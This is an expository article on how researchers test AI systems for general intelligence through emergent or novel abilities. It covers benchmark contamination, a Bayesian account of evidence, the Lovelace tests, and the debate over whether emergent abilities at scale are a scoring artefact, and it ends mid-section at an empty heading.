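# Tests of general intelligence that look for emergent capabilities

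## What it means to test for general intelligence by a new ability

General intelligence is the capacity to perform well across many kinds of task, including kinds one has not prepared for. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually test for it by counting a system's right answers to a large set of questions. The designers of a smaller group of tests instead look for one ability that nobody built into the system and that its training did not supply, and they treat finding it as decisive or nearly decisive evidence of general intelligence. In the Lovelace Test of 2001, a system passes by producing something its designers cannot explain. The ARC-AGI series consists of puzzles and games whose rules the player has to work out. In the Einstein test, a model trained only on older text has to reach a scientific discovery made after that text was written. Some people now treat AI solutions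 to open mathematical problems as the same kind of evidence.

Specialists disagree about whether general intelligence exists. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that it does, in machines or in people. Gopnik argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose keeping the concept of generality and dropping that of intelligence. They define generality as expected performance over a wide spread of tasks, with no hidden mental quantity behind it. The definition at the start of this section is close to theirs and does not depend on whether general intelligence exists.

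### Scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a benchmark score is the share of them that a system gets right under stated conditions. A capability is what the system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from the system's answers to particular questions.

Suppose two systems each score 80 out of 100 on a test of school algebra. The first reproduces 80 answers that were in its training data along with the questions, while the second had seen none of the questions and worked out 80 of them. On 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the first would get almost none right and the second would get about 80. Only the second can do algebra in any useful sense, but an evaluator could not tell which one that was from the original scores alone.

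Something close to the first system exists. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of a standard test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems into the training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change returned the scores to the baseline of practically zero. These models were tiny by current standards and had no mathematical skill. A large model that has seen a test will probably have both some memory of it and some skill, which makes its score harder to interpret.

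Memorisation is only one reason a test score can differ from a system's capability. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) separates performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a given test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which estimates the underlying properties that produce the result. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had earlier called the second approach "feature-oriented" and "ability-oriented". In Burden's example of a set of mazes, a performance-oriented report gives the percentage solved, while a capability-oriented one might give the largest maze the system can reliably solve. A score of 80% might mean very little if the mazes were easy, and it would fall if the examiner used harder ones, but the size limit should stay the same. Burden acknowledges that capability-oriented evaluation requires a good account of what makes a maze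 hard.

Hernández-Orallo, with Zhou, Pacchiardi and other colleagues, has since tried this at scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales to rate what each of 16,108 test questions demands, such as logical reasoning or specialised knowledge, and places 15 language models on the same scales. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model is expected to fail because its second ability is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, reports that such forecasts are about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. It also notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the two tests demand different things.

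### Three senses of "emergent"

Test designers call the abilities they look for emergent, a word with several meanings. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) identifies at least four in research on language models. One of them, "learned from the training data", is roughly the opposite of another. Three senses matter for tests of general intelligence.

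An ability can be emergent in the sense that nobody designed it into the system, and the Lovelace Test relies on this sense. Whether an ability qualifies then depends on what the designers intended or understood, and they may not know what their system learned from. Rogers and Luccioni give the example of ChatGPT, which produces plausible-looking but often illegal chess moves. This is to be expected of a system trained on web text, which includes a vast number of chess transcripts. They remark that if abilities like this count as emergent, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web.

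In the second sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made this definition standard, and studies of how abilities appear as models grow rely on it. The definition applies regardless of where the ability came from. A larger model can memorise more, so it might pass a test by recalling answers that a smaller model saw in training but did not retain.

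In the third sense, an ability is new if training did not supply it. Most of the tests rely on this sense: the early trials of GPT-4 on tasks unlike its training text, the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, the Einstein test, and the argument from newly solved mathematical problems. This sense bears most directly on general intelligence and is the hardest to establish. Rogers and Luccioni point out that proving it would require showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the output. Companies seldom disclose that data, and even for open models Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for tracing an output back to its evidence. Testers can try to avoid the problem by restricting the training text to what people had written before a chosen date, or by picking a question whose answer nobody knew. Either way, people can still dispute whether training supplied the ability, because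 the training data may well have contained the techniques combined in the solution to an open problem, even though it could not have contained the solution itself.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider these uses of "emergence" too loose. They would reserve the word for cases where researchers can identify a new, simpler internal representation that produces the ability, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules. Outward behaviour alone would never be enough to show emergence in this sense. That is a reasonable requirement for a theory of emergence, but a test designer who wants to know how a system will handle unfamiliar work can accept weaker evidence.

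### Why designers look outside the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their answers or close variants in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that include the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Question-and-answer sets for later rounds of training may resemble the benchmark. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, since a paraphrase or translation keeps the structure of the question. A new benchmark also has a short useful life, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), because copies spread quickly through repositories and forums.

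SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, consists of 500 software repairs from public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter.

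Training aimed at a known test is a separate problem and need not involve copying. Rogers and Luccioni observe that when a model does poorly in some area, a common remedy is to collect or generate more data for it. A developer could produce thousands of practice problems in the style of a benchmark without including any real items. The resulting score would reflect a real skill, but one the developer had prepared the system for. For much the same reason, François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills.

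Rogers and Luccioni doubt that an examiner can avoid this problem by writing new questions. They cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with the training text of a language model. A question that its author thinks is new can therefore closely resemble one in the training data. An examiner has to show that a question is novel, meaning that the answer could not have been copied or lightly adapted from the training data. Novelty in this sense is usually a matter of degree.

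### From one ability to general intelligence

Suppose that a system does show some ability X. How far should this move someone towards thinking that it is generally intelligent? That depends on two probabilities: the chance that a general system would show X in the test, and the chance that a narrow system would. A narrow system here is one that does well on some kinds of task and badly on kinds it was not prepared for. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

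odds of generality after the test = odds before × P(X if general) ÷ P(X if narrow)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that a system is general is 10% before the test, or odds of 1 to 9. A general system would show X with probability 0.9, and a narrow one with probability 0.3, perhaps because it saw the answers in training. A pass then multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 9, which raises the probability of generality to 25%. The system is still three times as likely to be narrow as general. If the designers control for novelty well enough to reduce the 0.3 to 0.03, a pass multiplies the original odds by 30, to 30 to 9, and the probability rises to about 77%.

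The probability that a system showing X is general depends mostly on how likely a narrow system is to show X. If general systems were certain to show X, but narrow ones still showed it with probability 0.3, the result would be 27% instead of 25%. To reach 95% from the same starting point, the chance of a narrow system passing must fall to about 0.005, or 1 in 200, so a decisive test needs that chance to be close to zero.

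Educational testing uses a similar quantity. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) describes models in which every question has a guess probability and a slip probability. The guess probability is the chance that someone without the required skills gets the answer right, by luck or through a shortcut, and the slip probability is the chance that someone with the skills gets it wrong. Much of the work in designing a test for a new ability is lowering the equivalent of the guess probability.

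Clean training data can only partly reduce the chance that a narrow system passes, because narrow systems have real skills too. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before. Krakauer and colleagues use calculators to separate capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot apply its methods to other kinds of problem. Suppose that, of the 0.3 above, 0.27 came from memorised answers and 0.03 from specialised skill. Perfect control of the training data would then raise the probability of generality to at most 77%. A higher probability would require a test of something that specialised skill is unlikely to provide, such as several unrelated abilities, or learning an unfamiliar kind of task during the test.

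More tests help if their results are independent. Two passes with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise odds of 1 to 9 to even. But if the answers to both tests leaked through the same website, the second pass adds almost no evidence to the first.

The starting odds also matter. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 99 will reach only 23% on the evidence that takes the first person to 77%, and neither has made a mistake. I would guess that some of the public argument over whether a given result "counts" is about starting odds.

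### When the ability does not appear

The reverse error is to conclude from a failed test that the system lacks the ability. Cognitive scientists guard against it with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, beginning with an example about babies. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare measurably longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone interprets this to mean that babies know about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge.

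For an AI system, the counterpart is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to get the system to show what it can do. Jo and Wilson argue that elicitation matters more for machines than the usual theory of testing allows. That theory treats a test-taker's errors as random noise that averages out over many questions. But the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text shift a language model's results systematically. Repeating a test a thousand times with the same bad prompt makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error the prompt causes.

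Faulty marking can hide an ability too. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for one task failed any repair that did not contain a function with a particular name, which the description never gave. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program gave a score of only about 70% to the reference solutions of their mathematics test, which are correct by definition.

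The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a general system passes with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.3, a failure is seven times as likely from the narrow system, and it lowers the probability of generality from 10% to under 2%. Now suppose that poor elicitation cuts both chances of passing by two thirds, to 0.3 and 0.1. A pass still raises the probability of generality to 25%, since the ratio is still 3, but a failure is now very weak evidence and lowers it only to 8%.

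Failure is better evidence that an ability is missing once the evaluator has removed other likely obstacles. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, but this may just be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which Firestone takes as stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

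However, an evaluator can help too much by writing a prompt that gives away part of the answer. OpenAI faced this problem in its contamination study, where one model had 15 turns to elicit memorized solutions from another. For every case that looked like strong contamination, OpenAI used a third model to check that the first had not revealed too much.

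## The Lovelace Test and outputs the designer cannot explain

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, which appears in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

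Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines can think. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect. He also asked whether people ever do anything really new.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The kind of surprise Turing described may show only that the observer was careless. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (tra38, 2015) quotes their example of a factory robot that attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper because of a bug or a hardware fault. Some designers take the result for the start of a new type of car. Bringsjord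 and his colleagues say that nobody would credit the robot with inventing it. But tra38 is less sure, since neither the designers nor the programmers had the idea.

### The three conditions

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci published their own test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). In Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. They complained that this encourages builders to trick the judge. Their alternative depends on how much the builder understands. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a conference paper from the same year, gives the definition in full. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes if and only if:

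1. A produces an output o.
2. A produced o by processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone with H's knowledge and resources can explain o from A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The first condition excludes almost nothing, because the output can be a sentence, a proof or a story, depending on what the examiner wants to test. The second excludes a robot whose output comes from a hardware fault. A robot with a software bug can meet the second condition because it can repeat its mistake, but it fails the third once a programmer finds the bug.

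The third condition excludes whatever the designer put in. The stand-in with H's knowledge prevents a system from passing just because its designer is forgetful. H may freeze the system, inspect its parts and take up to about two years to explain the output. Passing is therefore much harder than surprising the designer. Marks writes in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs often give results nobody anticipated, but that the question is whether the programmer can explain them afterward.

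Suppose Jones builds a program to write stories, and it produces a superb one. If Jones had typed in the story beforehand, he can explain the output and the program fails the test. If the program never produces anything else as good, the story may have been a fluke. But if the program keeps producing good stories, and Jones still has no idea how it writes them after studying the code for a year, Bringsjord would regard it, "at least provisionally", as genuinely creative.

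Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story generator, BRUTUS, which fails the test. It produced the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns" because Ferrucci had given it a set of bizarre modifiers, including "bleeding", and a grammar rule for using them in comparisons. He did this because research suggested that bizarre material engages readers. Both men had expected BRUTUS to fail. In a passage quoted by the blog Grand Text Auto (2008), they say they believe that human literary creativity is beyond computation, and that they aim for "the appearance of creativity".

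Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a theorem-proving program, solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and that the press calls the machine brilliant. OTTER still fails the Lovelace Test, however important or difficult the theorem is, because its user can explain the proof perfectly. The knowledge base is the encoded problem, the architecture is a search procedure, and the core functions are rules of inference.

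### What counts as an explanation of a neural network

People wrote every part of OTTER. With a neural network, by contrast, the designers choose the architecture and the training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the data. The designers can read every weight but may still be unable to say fully why the network gave a particular answer. Whether such a network passes the Lovelace Test depends on what "explain" means.

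When Bringsjord applied the test to OTTER, he counted an output as explained if the designers could list the stored data and the procedure that produced it. By that standard, a language model fails the test, because its designers can point to the weights, the layout of the network and the arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction of the next word, and they can replay any step. Any other program would fail too, since every program consists of stored data and a procedure. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that the original test is unbeatable, because anyone able to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time.

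If the designers must instead explain, in terms a person can follow, why the system produced this output and not another, then a small network that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats will pass. Its designers can't fully say why it accepted one blurred picture and rejected the next. Jones's program wrote a superb story, but the formal definition sets no standard for the quality of o, so the answer "cat" is enough. A narrow network is about as likely to pass in this way as a general one. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a 10% probability of generality stays at about 10%.

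Bringsjord has answered this problem in several ways, mostly in interviews with Mind Matters, a website whose publisher champions human exceptionalism. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he says that the test needs updating for deep learning. He would now appeal to an ideal observer who fully understands everything that went into the system. If even this observer could not tell how the system produced its work, he says, the result would be astonishing. He compares this with the position of neuroscientists, who have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of one of his novels.

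In the second part of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go with an unconventional move. He says engineers may not be able to follow how AlphaGo learned to play, but they know that a perfect strategy for Go exists and can define it. He says the same of keeping a car in its lane. He would be impressed only by a program that did something for which nobody has an algorithm, such as writing a good novel. This standard excludes many outputs, but it changes the test, because knowing that a perfect strategy exists doesn't explain how AlphaGo found its move. It also handles the cat photographs poorly, because nobody can write out a rule for recognising a cat, which is why engineers train networks to do it.

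His interviewer, Robert Marks, suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming. Bringsjord replied that this would be mere problem-solving, far from originating anything. But Marks's example seems more useful than the novel for testing general intelligence, because nobody prepared the system for the task. Bringsjord's better objection was that the two games have the same formal structure, so the step from one to the other is small.

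By 2022, in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, Bringsjord required two things: a remarkable artifact that nothing earlier anticipated, and designers who swear they have no clue how the machine made it. He thinks trained networks fail the second requirement because engineers set up the learning process and knew what data went in. But if that counts as explaining a machine's story, then a list of the books Updike read and a general account of how brains learn should count as explaining Updike's, which Bringsjord plainly doesn't believe. He may hold that the two cases differ because human creativity isn't computation, but then he has assumed the answer before running the test.

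In the same interview, he predicted that no AI would ever pass the test by writing a full-length novel or by doing work at the frontiers of mathematics and logic. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. If explaining the general procedure is enough to explain its output, those solutions fail the test under the 2001 definition for the same reason OTTER's proof does.

### When someone finds the explanation

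If two laboratories had identical copies of a network that wrote the same stories, but only one had the tools to explain them, the network would fail the Lovelace Test in that laboratory and pass in the other. A system could also pass this year and fail later, when researchers learn more about it. A designer could make a pass more likely by keeping bad records. General intelligence is a capacity of the system, so it should not depend on how much other people know about the system.

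Using an ideal observer solves the problem of the two laboratories, because the standard of knowledge no longer depends on who is looking. However, an observer who knew everything about an ordinary program, including its weights and inputs, could reproduce every output, and the test would again be impossible to pass. The observer therefore has to know less than everything, and Bringsjord has not specified how much less. He says only that there should be "some formal or mathematical way" to specify it.

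Another reply is to accept that passes can be withdrawn. Bringsjord's word "provisionally" allows for this, and revising a verdict on new evidence is normal. But whether a pass should be withdrawn depends on the explanation. If researchers find that the network copied its story from an obscure magazine, they should withdraw the pass. If they find that it chose an ending first and then planned scenes leading up to it, they have learned that it can plan, which is a reason to think better of it. But under the third condition, both discoveries count equally against the system.

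The test's aim of ruling out abilities that the designer supplied, the first of the three senses of "emergent", seems worth keeping. But a designer's inability to explain an output is weak evidence that the designer didn't supply the ability. In a Mind Matters (2025) interview, George Mappouras also complains that the test's terms are not well defined, and he proposes looking for new functions instead. An examiner finds something that a system can't do, checks that it has the information it would need, and sees whether it can develop the new function from that information. His example of a failure is an AI that could describe in words where the hands of a clock should be at 6:30 but could not produce a picture of it. An examiner can run this check without an explanation from the designers.

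### Lovelace 2.0

In 2014, Riedl proposed a different repair that replaced the third condition. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human judge chooses a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints it must meet, which can be anything the judge can express in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, and the girl and a talking cat save the world. The system passes if the judge agrees that the result is of the chosen type and meets every constraint. A referee, an expert on that type of artifact, can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The artifact doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled amateur could make.

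*Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) adopts the philosopher Margaret Boden's widely used criteria, under which creative products are new, surprising and valuable. Riedl objects that it is unclear how to measure any of these, which was a reason to leave beauty out of the test. A judge can, however, check fairly easily whether a story contains a talking cat.

For a score, each judge sets a series of challenges, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The system's score is the mean number of challenges passed per judge. Suppose that three judges examine two systems:

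| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
| System Q | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 |

P passed challenges with up to three, five and two constraints, for a total of 10 challenges and a mean of 3.33. Riedl's printed formula gives 4.33 because it averages the numbers of the first *failed* challenges (4, 6 and 3), although Riedl describes the result as challenges passed. Subtracting 1 corrects the score and doesn't change the ranking of systems.

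Q has the same score, though it did very well with one judge and badly with the other two. If each judge had asked for a different type of artifact, P would look more general than Q, but their mean scores would still be equal. Constraints also differ in difficulty. "Include a cat" and "make every sentence true in two senses" each count as one, and Riedl concedes that measuring their difficulty may need further work. Stopping at the first failure also makes the score very sensitive to reliability. If all the challenges were equally hard, a system that passed each with probability 0.9 would pass 9 on average before failing, and one with probability 0.95 would pass 19.

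The score doesn't depend on what the designer knows, so a system whose builders understood it completely could still do well. Riedl's test asks for performance on demand instead of output the designer can't explain, and it guards against stored answers by letting the judge combine constraints freely. A judge can pick five constraints from a list of 1,000 in about 8 trillion ways, so a system is unlikely to have a finished story stored for the set it gets. Its data may still include many stories about aliens and many about cats, however, so the judge can't show that the result is more than a light adaptation.

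Riedl argues that stories are a test of intelligence as well as creativity, because writing them takes common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds. In 2014 he said that no story generator then available would pass. As late as 2022, Bringsjord said that a machine could not turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. Language models now do this routinely. This is good evidence that they can follow unusual instructions, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence if a system that had mainly learned to write could do as well. Riedl set no score at which a system counts as intelligent, and he recommended the test mainly for comparing systems.

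### A trial with AI-generated art

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, revisits these ideas using pictures. The judges were 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive science or computer science. Gajewska took most of the AI images from those OpenAI had posted online to show its image generator, DALL-E 2. For each AI image, she looked for a human work with similar content and style.

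When the judges saw an AI image beside a human one, they correctly identified which was which 75.2% of the time over five pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, on a pair with a portrait of a dog as an astronaut, to 93.5%, on Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and an AI reworking of it. When they saw one picture at a time, they were right 46.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But there were only three single pictures, and 78% of the judges were wrong about one of them, a melancholy puppy in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper. Without that picture, the average would have been about 59%.

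The judges also rated how much they liked two AI and two human pictures. The AI pictures averaged 3.3 out of 5 and the human pictures 3.2. These averages were close because the judges preferred the AI picture in one matched pair (3.9 to 2.7) and the human picture in the other (3.4 to 3.0).

Gajewska concludes that AI systems can match human quality in image generation. The study used so few pictures, all chosen in advance, that it shows at most that some good AI images can pass for human work when there is nothing to compare them with. It is closer to Turing's test than to either Lovelace test, because nobody asked DALL-E 2's designers to explain an image and the judges set no constraints. Gajewska suggests next having a judge give the same constraints to the image generator and to a human, over several rounds with different judges, and then compare the results.

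## Abilities that appear as language models grow

The Lovelace tests examine one system at a time. Researchers can also compare language models that differ mainly in size and look for abilities that only the larger ones have. Jason Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and infer that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

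### Tasks that only the larger models could do

A language model's size here means the number of weights in its network or the amount of computation used to train it, which usually rise together. In the clearest cases of emergence, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite.

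MMLU is a test made up of four-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history and law. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. In another test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and the same basic design, later did better than chance.

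Many of the examples come from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The tasks include unscrambling words, reading the phonetic alphabet and answering questions in Persian. This variety made BIG-bench a good place to look for abilities that nobody had set out to produce. Wei and colleagues' full list has 137 emergent abilities, and Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci still refer readers to it in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

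The models behind these results date from 2020 to 2022, and current ones routinely do much harder mathematics than three-digit addition. Even in 2022, the size at which an ability appeared was not a fixed property of the task. An ability described as "absent in smaller models" was absent only from the smaller models trained so far. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where two larger models had not, perhaps because it had better training data. Following written instructions seemed at first to require 68 billion weights, but another group soon achieved something similar with 11 billion.

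### How marking can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from what a language model computes. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so better predictions mean a lower loss. As models grow, the average loss usually falls smoothly. The probability p of getting a single token right then rises smoothly too, because

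p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the examiner accepts it only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself L times:

P(exact match) ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
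| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the second, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 points. Between the last two rows, its errors fall by less than one, yet the score rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model suddenly learned the task near the end, although most of the improvement came earlier.

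A small test can also hide a weak ability. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and its examiner could easily conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

Multiple-choice marking can also make scores jump. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and full marks if it gives it 0.51. If this probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the total score rises sharply even though the probabilities have barely changed.

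The addition scores above fit this account fairly well. If a sum needs three correct digits, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Per-digit accuracy rose by roughly 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the improvement did not speed up. The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors in different digits are independent, when a mistake in carrying can spoil more than one digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and use it only as an approximation.

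### Tests of the marking explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With enough additional test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

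Their second test used published BIG-bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two methods anyway, so rescoring the same answers is a better test. The researchers did this for Google's LaMDA models. Abilities that had jumped under multiple-choice marking improved smoothly under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

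Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some jumps were flukes. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models, and anyone who searches that many combinations will probably find a few jumps by chance. (They put the total at about a million, though their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

In the third test, the researchers created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild pictures suddenly appeared. They produced similar jumps in networks that read handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got every character in a group right. The test shows that the scoring method can create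 a jump in a network that is improving steadily, but it can't show how many of the 137 listed abilities arose that way.

The researchers wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

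Exact-match scoring suits arithmetic because someone who asks for a sum wants every digit to be right. A jump in the exact-match score is therefore a real change in what people can use the model for. The argument that such jumps come from the scoring method is strongest against the separate claim that something in the model must have changed suddenly.

### Jumps that remain under smoother marking

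Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word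 problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, which means they gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer still began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they point out that this is misleading because a model can improve its score substantially just by becoming less confident. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right a quarter of the time has an average score of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer. The smooth curves for LaMDA may partly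 reflect this effect, which would make them weaker evidence that the underlying ability was growing all along.

The threshold has two limitations. The value of 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokens. Also, both tests that Du and colleagues rescored are four-option exams, which require a model to handle the format as well as know the subject.

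Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite earlier work that attributes the jump on MMLU to the question format, and their own experiment fits this. They took a small model, replaced its final layers with random numbers, and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times with different random numbers. When questions made up 10% of the text, the retrained models fell into two groups. One scored about 0% because its models did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method had not created them. The gap was sudden, but much of it concerned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Du's models were already choosing among the options before they reached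 the threshold, so the format may explain less of their jump.

### Luck and internal change

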